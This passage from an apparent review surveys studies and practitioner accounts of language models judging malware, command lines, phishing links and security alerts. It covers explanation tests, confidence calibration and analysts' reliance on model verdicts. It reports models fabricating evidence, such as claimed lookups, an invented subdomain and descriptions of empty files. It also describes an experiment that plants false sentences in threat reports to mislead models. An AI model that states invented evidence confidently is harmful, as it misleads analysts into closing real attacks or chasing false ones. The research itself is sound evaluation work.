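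These results suggest that the models often marked code that antivirus products react to. The evidence would be much stronger with a control that deleted the same number of lines at random, but Wang and colleagues describe none. Some antivirus products recognize a known file by its hash or by an exact sequence of text, and almost any edit can defeat such a match. Deleting a harmless line that defines a variable could also break the script. The paper's statistical tests show that the fall in scores is far too large to be chance, but they can't separate the effect of deleting these particular lines from that of deleting any lines.

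The study also used VirusTotal results both to confirm which scripts were malicious and to judge the explanations. The antivirus products behind these results often disagree about tools with legitimate uses. All five models called the same four malicious scripts benign, and these had an average VirusTotal score of only 18.1%. Scripts of this kind collect network settings, change file dates or take screenshots. An administrator might have reason to do any of these things, so the models may have been right about some of the four scripts.

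The deletion test doesn't show why a model reached its verdict. To find that out, a tester would have to change the input and query the model again, as with the suspicious names in AuditBench. The test also can't assess the reasons for most false alarms, because a script that no antivirus product flags has no score to lower. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the benign scripts. Anand and colleagues also left out false alarms when they scored explanations, although a misleading explanation does the most harm in these cases because it can persuade an analyst to act on a harmless event.

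Deletion also doesn't test the written explanation, because a model could mark the right lines and describe them wrongly, for example by saying that a script downloads a file when it uploads one. Wang and colleagues compared the models' explanations with VirusTotal's using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and all the models scored between 82% and 85%. But an explanation with that mistake could still score well, because "uploads a file" and "downloads a file" are very similar phrases. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't fully capture factual correctness and plan to have experts review the explanations.

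In a second round, the researchers added the output of a conventional classifier that had analysed records of what each script did when it ran. This slightly improved Gemma 3's result but made the fall in scores smaller for the other four models. This may be because the classifier's output described system events, which are hard to match to particular lines of code.

### Invented evidence in earlier models

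The clearest cases of invention come from models that are now several years old. In the npm study, GPT-3.5 flagged 195 harmless packages, and Zahan and colleagues attributed 173 of these errors to hallucination. Most of the files were empty or nearly empty. One contained only the words "place holder", and GPT-3.5 concluded that the code was probably gathering system information and sending it to an outside server. GPT-4, which flagged only three harmless packages in the whole test, correctly answered that there was no code to analyse.

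The false claim about the placeholder file may have come from the prompt, where the first example of malware was "Sending System Data Over the Network". The file contained nothing to describe, so the model may have described the example. In some other reports, the model just repeated the answer template, leaving "Purpose of this source code" in the field for the code's purpose. Kim and colleagues found much the same behaviour in small models almost three years later.

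Asking GPT-3.5 to check its work did not prevent these errors. For each file, it wrote five reports, then five critiques of them, then a final version. Zahan and colleagues found that successive reports were often nearly identical and repeated the original mistake.

In the spring of 2023, Kaspersky tested GPT-3.5 with even less text. The model saw only links, not the websites they led to. Of these links, 2,322 led to phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, and 2,943 were safe. Securelist's *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?* reports that when the prompt asked whether a link led to a phishing site, the model caught 87.2% of the phishing links and wrongly flagged 23.2% of the safe ones. When the prompt asked whether the link was safe to visit, the model caught 93.8% but wrongly flagged 64.3% of the safe ones.

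Changing the prompt changed the model's answer from "safe" to "unsafe" for 1,210 safe links, and from "unsafe" to "safe" for only two. Chance can't explain this, because only 4.5% of the answers changed when the researchers asked the model an identical question twice for 200 links. But the wording of the question may not be the only cause, because the second prompt also dropped the role of a "guru" security assistant, no longer asked for reasons or the company being imitated, and added a request for a confidence figure. Securelist suggests that "safe" is a vaguer idea than "phishing", which is plausible because few people would promise that an unfamiliar link is safe.

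The model also cited evidence it could not have had. It reported that a lookup of one domain showed a registration date of 14 October 2020 and a hidden owner, criticized the layout of a supposed eBay page, and called a site's security certificate invalid. Kaspersky's *ChatGPT phishing fantasies* (2023), a summary of the test, notes that many explanations were misleading "despite the confident tone". Neither account gives a rate, and Securelist picked its examples to show the model at its worst.

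If a model has no tools, any statement that it looked something up is false, even if the date it gives turns out to be correct, so an analyst can reject such claims without checking them. The format of the answer is another reason for caution. Kaspersky's first prompt asked for the verdict before the reasoning. Since the model produces its text in order, the written reasons could not have influenced the verdict.

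### How far this applies to command lines

None of these studies tested bare command lines. The closest case is the encoded PowerShell command, in which the Base64 after `-enc` decodes to UTF-16LE text. Seven indicators in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* require only this decoding. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered six of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro four and Gemini 2.5 Flash three. Seven cases are too few to rank the models, but an ordinary program can do this decoding without error, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

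Command lines are easier in one respect, because they are short. The recent JavaScript samples in the benchmark average about 326,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Kim and colleagues found that models generally recovered less and failed to answer more often as scripts grew longer. A single command should rarely be long enough to cause these problems. Most of its indicators will also be plainly visible, and the strongest models did best on indicators of that kind.

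On the other hand, a command often contains too little to support an explanation. The inventory command from earlier names a script but shows none of its code, so any description of what the script does is a guess from its name. The nearly empty npm files had a similar lack of content. GPT-4 handled them well in 2023, and current models may too, but the newer benchmarks don't test inputs with so little content. Nearly every script in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* contains at least one real indicator, whereas most commands in a live log contain none. The benchmark's figures could therefore overstate precision in everyday use.

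The difficulty with purpose applies almost unchanged to command lines, as the inventory command showed. The deletion test would need changes because VirusTotal scans files, not the text of commands. A tester could instead remove the option that a model cites as the reason for its verdict, such as `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`, and see whether the verdict changes.

The error rates from Kaspersky's test are too old to predict how a current model would behave, but the test is easy to repeat with commands. A team could ask its model about the same few hundred harmless commands in two wordings, "Is this malicious?" and "Is this safe to run?", and ask each question twice. If many more verdicts change between the wordings than between the repeats, the false positive rate depends on how the analyst phrases the question.

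## Measurements of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A verdict is more useful to an analyst when it comes with a reliable probability. For instance, the earlier rule for when to flag a command requires the probability that the command is malicious, which a bare "malicious" or "benign" doesn't provide. Some tools, such as aegish, have the model state its confidence, but a figure of 0.95 is reliable only if about 95% of the verdicts with that figure are right.

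### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that the number may reflect habits of language more than real uncertainty.

A tester can also use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one, so the tester can read the probability of "malicious" at the point where the verdict comes. Not every provider discloses these probabilities, and they are no longer useful if the model reasons in writing first. Khanna and colleagues found that their model usually stated its verdict in the reasoning, and then gave the label a probability near 100% whether it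 was right or wrong.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how often it gives the same verdict. Four matching verdicts out of five give 80%. This takes several times as much computation and measures only stability, so a model that misreads `clear_logs` the same way every time would score 100%.

No single measure of a model's confidence is the best calibrated in every case. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on cause-and-effect questions and found that stated confidence was the best calibrated for Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset, while token probabilities were the best calibrated for Llama 3.3 70B on another.

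### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of verdicts, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right and conf(b) their average confidence. The Brier score looks at each verdict separately:

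Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in verdict i, and y_i is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is the best possible value of both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and 70 are right. All of them fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Each right verdict adds 0.05² to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.95², which gives

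(70 × 0.0025 + 30 × 0.9025) / 100 ≈ 0.27

If the model had stated 70% for the same verdicts, the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.21. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.25 as the Brier score for stating 50% on everything, which expresses no confidence either way. The model that stated 95% scored worse than that.

The remaining 0.21 comes from giving right and wrong verdicts the same confidence, which ECE doesn't penalize. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

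When attacks are rare, a model can have a near-perfect ECE and Brier score without detecting any of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are malicious and a model calls every command benign with 99% confidence. It is right 99% of the time, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is about 0.01. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions aimed at language models, therefore scores detectors' confidence on missed attacks separately.

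### Good ranking with poor calibration

Confidence can also be useful for sorting verdicts when it doesn't match accuracy. Suppose the model states 99% for each of the 70 right verdicts and 95% for each of the 30 wrong ones. Every right verdict now ranks above every wrong one, so an analyst who rechecks everything below 97% will find all the errors. But the average confidence is 97.8% and the accuracy is still 70%, so the ECE is about 0.28. The Brier score is still about 0.27, and a program that accepts every verdict above 90% would accept all 30 errors.

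With enough labelled verdicts, a team could correct this by treating a verdict stated with 95% confidence as probably wrong. The correction would work only as long as new commands resembled the labelled ones.

In tests, one model can rank examples better than another without being better calibrated. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of prose, on 47,611 examples. The task was to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Jev ranked attacks better than Prompt Guard 2, a specialized detector, but was not consistently better calibrated than a version of Prompt Guard 2 with rescaled probabilities.

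### GPT-4o on threat reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured calibration on a related security task. They used 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words, on the campaigns of 86 attacker groups. Earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. In the extraction task, a model read a report and listed the group, the campaign's start date, the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities the group exploited, and how it got in (the attack vectors). In the generation task, the model received only a group's name and description and had to supply facts such as its country and goals from memory.

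Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, but only GPT-4o provided the token probabilities they needed to measure calibration. They calculated the confidence for each field of the answer by multiplying the probabilities of that field's tokens. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the Brier score.

| Fact | Instructions only | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
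|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraction** | | | |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CVE | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| **Generation** | | | |
| Goals | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Type of group | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| Country | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
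| CVE | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Attack vector | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 1.00 |

Given only instructions, GPT-4o got 28% of the campaigns wrong. Its ECE and Brier score were both close to 28% too, as would be expected of a model that is almost 100% confident in nearly every answer.

Adding examples to the prompt raised the ECE for seven of the nine facts, and so did fine-tuning (further training on labelled cases). Three of the increases from examples were only 0.01. The increases from fine-tuning were mostly larger, partly because the model also became less accurate. Its precision on campaigns fell from 72% to 58%, but its confidence evidently didn't fall with it.

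A small test set may explain part of the increase in ECE in the generation figures, though several Brier scores also got worse. Mezzi and colleagues tested the versions with examples and fine-tuning on a held-out 30% of the data, which is about 25 groups. Their tests without examples must have covered more groups, since one model scored 0.02 and a single right answer out of 25 would be 0.04. ECE tends to be higher on small samples because chance differences within each bin count as error.

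GPT-4o's result for generated attack vectors after fine-tuning is especially hard to interpret. Its precision was 1.00, so every vector it named was right, but its Brier score was also 1.00, which would normally mean complete confidence in wrong answers. That score may have counted missing answers as errors. The extraction figures are better evidence that examples and fine-tuning don't reliably fix overconfidence.

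### A follow-up with newer models

In *From Unreliable to Usable* (October 2026), Qian tested two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger one, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the same collection of reports. Qian preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before the evaluation and committing to report failures as negative results. To pass on ranking, the 30% of answers with the highest confidence had to have a precision at least 10 percentage points above the overall precision.

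Qian treats consistency, ranking and calibration as separate properties. A model can give the same answer in every run without being right, and its stated confidence can rank answers usefully without matching their accuracy. Qian asked the models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Qian also asked them to extract the same facts five times and counted how often each answer appeared.

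The models' stated confidence was very badly calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53 to 0.94 for the two inexpensive models and 0.63 to 0.94 for GPT-6.1-Sol. More than 97% of the confidence figures in the test were 80 or higher, but only 5% to 32% of the answers were right. For CVEs, agreement across runs was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.21 compared with 0.84 to 0.94.

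These figures look worse than those of Mezzi and colleagues partly because Qian's scoring is stricter. The answer key lists only the main facts of each incident, and a model loses credit for every other CVE or group it lists. Qian estimates that 66% of the false positives were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an older attack, and that another 20% were relevant to the incident but missing from the key. Only about 1% had no support in the text. These shares are approximate because language models did the classification. When Qian rescored a sample by relevance to the incident, the calibration of agreement improved in five of six cases, but stated confidence remained just as overconfident.

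The next table shows how many percentage points of precision a reviewer would gain by taking only the top 30% of answers, ranked in different ways:

| Model and fact | By stated confidence | By agreement across runs | By number of mentions in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, groups | +4.2 | +17.9 | +36.7 |
| DeepSeek, CVEs | +6.3 | +11.8 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek, attack techniques | +6.6 | +15.3 | −3.4 |
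| GLM, groups | +31.9 | +22.5 | +34.0 |
| GLM, CVEs | +10.9 | +13.1 | +8.2 |
| GLM, attack techniques | +7.6 | +15.7 | −6.3 |

Agreement passed the 10-point mark in all six cases, and stated confidence passed it in two. On the larger training portion, agreement passed in four of six, and the gain for CVEs was only about 6 points. Counting mentions worked best for groups, since the main attacker's name appears often in a report, but it made the ranking of attack techniques worse.

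Even with a better ranking, most of the top answers can be wrong. Ranking CVE answers by agreement raised precision from 5% or 6% overall to 17–19% in the top 30%. At those rates, the top 30% contains nearly all of the right CVEs, so a reviewer could skip the rest of the list, but more than four in five of the answers left to check would be wrong. For groups, 11 of the 13 top-ranked answers were wrong. Qian concludes that confidence can help reviewers decide which answers to check first but can't replace review.

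Qian then added one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence attributed the attack to a different organization, DeepSeek accepted it in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, with high confidence. This is a harsh test, because a human reader with only the altered report might believe the sentence too. The models failed more clearly when Qian added a fake CVE and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still linked it to the attack in 27% of the reports, and GLM in 4.5%. Checking for agreement across runs does little to catch these errors, because the model reads the same misleading sentence every time. An attacker can mislead a model that judges command lines in the same way, by choosing a file name or adding a reassuring comment.

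On 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025, using confidence again improved the ranking in all six cases, but the old cut-offs no longer suited the data. A team that adopts a cut-off would have to readjust it for its own data.

### Confidence in verdicts on commands and alerts

Both studies test how well models identify the facts a report contains. A command usually doesn't state its purpose, so their calibration figures can't be assumed to apply to verdicts on commands. No published study seems to give an ECE or Brier score for a general-purpose language model judging commands, processes or alerts. Some alert studies use confidence thresholds, and their results provide partial evidence about calibration.

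Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on 114 alerts from a simulated company network, 65 of which belonged to attacks. The model received each alert with related events and information about the people and devices involved. When a stated confidence of 0.7 was enough to close an alert, the model closed 31 alerts that included part of an attack. Canale then let it close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and a separately calculated risk score was below 0.9. This kept 14 of the 31 open, but the model still closed the other 17 with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

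Canale's counts allow a rough check of calibration. Under the stricter rule the model closed 60 alerts, of which 38 were false alarms and 22 belonged to attacks. It was therefore right about 63% of the time when it stated at least 90%. (Five of the 22 showed the model none of the attack's events, so those errors were hard to avoid.)

That 63% also depends on the unusually high share of attacks. The model closed 78% of the false alarms and 34% of the attack alerts. At the same rates, in a queue where one alert in 100 belonged to an attack, more than 99% of its closures would be right and a stated confidence of 90% would be too low, even though it would still close about a third of the attack alerts. A calibration figure from one queue is therefore a poor guide to calibration in a queue with a different share of attacks.

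Training can also make a model's stated confidence meaningless. Canale fine-tuned a small model on answers that all contained a confidence of 0.9, and the model then stated 0.9 every time. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but didn't test this.

A program or a person also has to apply the threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed about the same when the penalty for wrong answers rose, and the models failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain. This fits the earlier finding that models keep guessing even when the prompt includes a penalty.

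Khanna and colleagues ran the closest study to a calibration test on commands, using Windows detections that include command lines along with other context. The probability of the label was useless as a measure of confidence after the model had reasoned, so they had a second copy of the model read the detection, the reasoning and the verdict, and answer "correct" or "incorrect". They used the probability of that answer as the confidence. Without training, the second copy gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 0.73, so no threshold could separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

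Khanna and colleagues trained a confidence figure and chose a threshold at which 98.0% of the benign verdicts were right on two weeks of data. On the following week's data, only 90.8% were right, so about 9% of closures were wrong, up from 2%. Precision for malicious verdicts hardly changed, from 99.0% to 98.9%. A simpler model that gave a label without reasoning kept its benign precision above 98%, but at that level it could close only 22% of the benign detections, compared with 65% for the full system. The full system's drop in benign precision means that even a specially trained confidence figure needs regular checks against new labels.

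Benign and malicious verdicts need separate confidence figures. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 1,000 detections and was right in 96% of its malicious verdicts but only 54% of its benign ones. A single confidence figure based on its overall accuracy of 67% would be much too low for malicious verdicts and too high for benign ones.

### What a test on commands would need

A tester would first have to ask a clear question, such as "How likely is this command to be malicious?", because "How confident are you?" could also refer to the model's explanation. For the inventory command, with an intruder behind one run in a thousand, a calibrated model should answer 0.1%. The test data would therefore have to include repeated runs of such commands, with malicious and harmless runs in realistic proportions, or the tester would have to reweight the results to match a live log. To score AuditBench's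 low, medium and high ratings this way, a tester would have to define each one numerically.

The test would also need unfamiliar attacks, because a test with only familiar ones could miss overconfidence. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) used a design for web requests that a command test could copy, removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data and from the data used to set thresholds. When path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, was removed, a trained detector gave 37% to 60% of those attacks less than a 5% probability of being malicious. With path traversal in its training data, the detector sent nearly all of the same requests on for closer examination.

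Kisielewicz and colleagues also made "benign twins" by replacing only the attack in a request with a harmless value. Jev sent 37% of these twins on for examination, which suggests it was reacting partly to the shape of the request. For commands, a tester could keep `certutil -decode` and replace a malicious file with an ordinary certificate. If the two command lines were identical, the model should give both the same probability.

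The sample would have to be large, particularly for high confidence. By the same calculation as for false alarms, a tester would need about 300 verdicts stated at 99% confidence, all of them correct, to confirm an error rate of no more than 1%. Benign and malicious verdicts would each need a sample of that size. The tester should then repeat the measurement on later data, using the same commands to measure stated confidence, agreement across runs and, where available, token probabilities.

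## Reports from practicing malware and incident analysts

Analysts who try a model on a file they have already examined can see which of its claims are wrong, and often why. Their accounts show in detail how errors arise but not how often, because the analysts pick the samples, usually try only a few, and are more likely to write about a striking result than a dull one. Counts like those of Kim and colleagues are more useful for estimating rates. Most of the models in these accounts could use tools or lookups, so the reports also give an early view of what can go wrong with grounded verdicts.

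### A lookup that returned nothing

Bruneau's test of Gemma 4 in August 2026 is an example of a failed lookup. He gave the model text from VirusTotal and CyberGordon, along with the ten most frequent hashes from a sensor running Cowrie, a decoy that lets attackers log in and records what they do. He asked whether the activity matched anything on the two sites, how to protect the sensor, and which malware families the top three files belonged to.

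The text from both sites turned out to be boilerplate, such as a request to enable JavaScript. The model therefore knew nothing about the files beyond their hashes and how often attackers had downloaded them. Its verdicts were closed-book in practice, even though the procedure included two lookups. Its output noted the problem and then drew conclusions anyway:

| Subject | What the output described as missing or uncertain | What it asserted anyway |
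|---|---|---|
| The two sites | Both returned only boilerplate, and a missing result doesn't mean a file is safe | VirusTotal is better for quick identification, CyberGordon for historical background |
| The top three files | No threat intelligence was available for these hashes | The first is a botnet or loader, the second a backdoor or keylogger, the third a credential stealer or dropper |
| The attack | High download counts don't automatically confirm malicious intent | The repeated downloads confirm "successful compromise and established persistence" |

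The model based the malware types on "high-volume command-and-control behavior", meaning traffic between malware and its operator. But a download count doesn't show whether a program records keystrokes or steals passwords. The output qualified the second and third labels with "potentially" and "may", but described the evidence for the first as "classic indicators".

The claim of a successful compromise has a different fault. Cowrie is a decoy meant to be attacked, so logins and downloads show that it is working. The output names Cowrie, so the model had the information to avoid this mistake, but it recommended isolating the host and copying its disk for forensic investigation. It also took the downloads as a sign of attempted data theft, although the attackers were bringing files onto the decoy.

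The instructions may have contributed. In them, Bruneau asked how to stop attackers from compromising the sensor, which suggests an ordinary machine that needs protection, and asked for malware families without offering "unknown" as an answer.

Bruneau drew a milder conclusion, calling the output "a nice summary" as long as the model gets the right tools for gathering more information. The output partly supports him, since it identified the failed lookups and recommended repeating them. But an analyst who copied only the three malware types into a ticket would lose that warning. A short program could prevent this by checking that each page contains a result for the hash before passing it to the model. The test used a small version of Gemma 4, and a stronger model might have left the malware types blank.

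### Mistakes on familiar samples

In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), Karsten Hahn, a malware analyst at the German security company, describes testing language models on malware samples he already knew well. He gave the models two virtual machines with analysis tools, so they could take files apart and run them. The first sample was an Office document that exploits a flaw in Equation Editor, an old Office component for writing formulas.

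GPT 5.1-mini labeled the document clean because it contained no macros, the small programs that Office files can carry. But it flagged one item as very suspicious, the domain `decalage.info`. This is the website of oletools, a legitimate set of programs for examining Office files. Oletools prints this address above its results, and the model treated it as part of the document. GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake.

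To catch this mistake, a program would have to search for the domain in the original document, not in the text the model received. A team could also strip such headers from tool output before the model reads it, much as Gwak and colleagues told their model to ignore traces of log collection.

The stronger models did better on the same document, with help. GPT 5.1 noticed something unusual but found no proof of an attack until Hahn told it to look for the Equation Editor weakness. It then found the attacker's code, ran it in an emulator and printed the web address of the next stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the attack without a hint but failed to find the web address, because it searched for plain text and the malicious code builds the address only when it runs. Hahn then suggested emulation, which worked immediately.

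Hahn could give these hints because he had already solved the sample, so his results show what the models can do under expert guidance. An analyst with an unfamiliar document might have accepted GPT 5.1's first answer and closed the case.

Hahn then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus write full reports on malware that he had already written about. He added verification passes, in which the model went back to the sample to check details such as IP addresses, hashes and file paths. Even after five passes, he found "frequent" mistakes in important parts of the reports, including indicators, the relationships between files, and the locations where malware installs itself to survive a restart. He gives no count of the mistakes. The finding fits the mixed results that Sun and colleagues had with self-review.

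He trusted the models' verdicts least of all. The models often misjudged how important a finding was, and when they had VirusTotal results, they based their verdicts mostly on those. This is a particular problem at G DATA, because its analysts receive the samples that automatic scanners get wrong. On more ordinary files, following VirusTotal would probably give the right verdict more often, but the model would then add little. Forbidding the models from basing verdicts on VirusTotal results solved only part of the problem, because they still drew hasty conclusions from other evidence.

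Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou encountered the same reliance on VirusTotal in early trials of the AI assistant they developed for a university SOC, which they reported in February 2026 in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. One alert, from a rule that looked for a database function called REVERSE, warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The model treated the alert and VirusTotal's detections as strong evidence, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the server.

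One of the researchers then asked the model to check the traffic. It was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the model changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The model had access to this evidence from the start. The published instructions tell it to inspect the traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, but Banstola and colleagues don't say whether they added this guidance before or after the mistake.

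### Too much hesitation in 2023

Early trials often ran into the opposite problem. In July and August 2023, Check Point Research gave GPT-4 highlights from two VirusTotal reports (*GPT vs Malware Analysis*, 2023). One report was on the GandCrab ransomware and the other on a program labelled "Apple Push", which 2 of 71 antivirus products had flagged. The model could ask for a search or test, and the researchers would give it the result.

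GPT-4 could state many relevant facts, such as that ransomware often deletes Windows backup copies so that victims can't restore their files. It was much worse at choosing what to do next. An analyst would read the ransom note to identify the ransomware, but GPT-4 requested the note only after a hint. For the Apple program, it suggested calling the two antivirus companies to ask for their reasons. One trial ended with "Potentially malicious, further investigation required".

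The researchers rewrote the prompt to forbid the answer "further investigation required", require exactly one concrete next step, and tell the model to give a verdict once it had enough evidence. Adding an invented example that showed when to stop also helped. With these changes, GPT-4 completed both cases at about the level of "an analyst with 3 days of experience".

Such a prompt would be risky for a model that sees only the inventory command and can't request the script, because the right answer is then "further investigation required."

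Check Point Research presents the work as a summary of impressions, not an objective test. Two samples can't establish that models in 2023 were generally too hesitant. The contrast with Hahn's experience is also weak evidence of a change over time, because he used different samples, tools and instructions.

### Results that an analyst can run

Hahn was skeptical of language models until a much less experienced analyst posted a script, written with AI, that unpacked every stage of a malware sample. By then, Hahn had spent half an hour getting to the second stage.

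Hahn's own tests included a harder sample that had taken him about six hours to analyze by hand, including the time to write a script that decrypted its hidden files. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Hahn's script also worked on similar samples and theirs worked on only one. He suggests allowing another hour to check and generalize the script, which brings the total to an hour and a half, about a quarter of the original time.

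G DATA's tests favour scripts over written reports because a script gives feedback. If the decryption method is wrong, the script fails or produces nonsense, and the model can try again. An analyst can then run the finished script, and a successful run confirms several claims at once, including where the malware stores its hidden program and how that program is encrypted. Hahn warns that a script could just print an invented web address, so someone should read it briefly before running it.

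A working script doesn't prove the sample is malicious, since legitimate software also compresses and encrypts its files. Decoding a PowerShell command likewise doesn't show who ran it or why.

The models also found things that Hahn had missed. A year earlier, he had analyzed in detail an application with about ten thousand files, far too many for a person to read. A model found a leftover file path in it containing the project's name, which may help link the program to its developer. If the model names the file, an analyst can easily open it and check a finding like this before relying on it. The models also supplied background on subjects outside Hahn's specialty.

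### A claim that nobody could check

Another G DATA account, *LLMs in Security Research* (September 2026), describes a malware report that left out the information needed to check it. According to G DATA, someone sent the company a file its products had not detected, along with a link to an article that supposedly analyzed it as malware. G DATA's analysts found the file was clean.

The article was several months old and gave no file hash. It listed the identifiers of some browser extensions, but by then those identifiers led to different files. The analysts therefore couldn't tell whether the article was wrong or was right about a different file.

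The analysts also thought the wording sounded AI-generated. The G DATA account considers this weak evidence, because readers have said the same about articles its writer wrote without AI. The case therefore does not establish that a model wrote the article or that the article contained an error.

It still shows how a grounded verdict can go wrong. A model with web search could find the same article, cite it and call the clean file malware. The citation would be real, but an analyst who followed it would end up with the same unanswered questions. If the article had included a hash, comparing it with the file's hash would have shown whether the article was about the same file.

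### What analysts do with the answers

These accounts come from people who were looking for mistakes. An analyst with a queue of alerts may read an answer less carefully. Several studies have observed analysts at work, but none has measured how often they accept a wrong answer.

Singh and colleagues found that analysts at eSentire asked GPT-4 for a judgement, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4% of all their questions. Among the 950 questions about commands, the share was 3%, or roughly 28 questions from seven analysts. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) grouped questions from the same analysts by topic and found that about 40% were attempts to understand complex strings of text. They suggest adding a right-click option that sends a command line to a model for analysis.

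Analysts who ask the model to explain a command, rather than judge it, make the decision themselves but can still be misled. If the model wrongly describes a command as only listing files, the analyst may close the alert.

Singh and colleagues noticed some errors in the logs. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others continued for months despite apparent errors. These cases show only how people react to errors they probably noticed. If an analyst believed a wrong answer, the log would look like any other conversation. *AI cybersecurity study*, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, announces a follow-up that will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. That could reveal more about errors the analysts noticed, but someone would have to check the answers to find the others.

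A study at the university SOC came closer, because it compared what the model proposed with what the analysts filed. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, examined 108 tickets that six analysts had worked on with the assistant between late April and the end of July 2026. The assistant mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and could search logs and look up addresses, so its verdicts were grounded. Analysts used at least part of its text in 98 tickets but kept its verdict in only 72. The study's published counts imply this breakdown:

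| Model's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. They may have been right every time, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study couldn't have detected a wrong one. A wrong benign verdict is a missed attack, the error that practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared most. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, because they had read the model's reasoning first.

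When the analysts changed a verdict, they often had information that the model lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases that they closed as benign, 15 came from the same alert about Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at the university often set these up for ordinary reasons. The model had no record showing this, as with the nightly backups that another SOC's model kept flagging.

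In seven tickets, the model's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider six of these matters of judgement, including four in which the firewall had already blocked the traffic. In the seventh, the model made a clear mistake. A computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, so a rule raised an alert, which linked to a file of that malware as background reading. The model reported the file as if it were on the computer, although its search had found no sign of it there.

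Analysts had been reluctant to use the assistant until it began attaching screenshots of its lookups. A screenshot protects well against an invented result, because the program takes it directly from the website and the language model can't alter it. In Bruneau's test, screenshots might have made the failed lookups obvious. But they wouldn't have prevented the mistake about the password stealer, because VirusTotal's page on that file was genuine but unrelated to the computer under investigation.

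On another ticket, the model named a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The subdomain looked believable because it matched the pattern described in the alert, and the analyst discovered that the model had invented it only by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues recorded no other fabrication in the 108 tickets, but analysts sent the model a follow-up message on only 17 of them, so they never asked it where the details in most drafts came from. The researchers also gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, and these analysts chose which tickets to try. Less experienced analysts might have missed the invented subdomain.

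In Thurner and colleagues' interviews, a few practitioners admitted that they don't always check the tool's output, and the group as a whole rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One manager expected people to skip the review once because the tool had been working well, "and then they skip it again and again". More of them may skip checks than admitted it, since people tend to present their own habits favourably in interviews.

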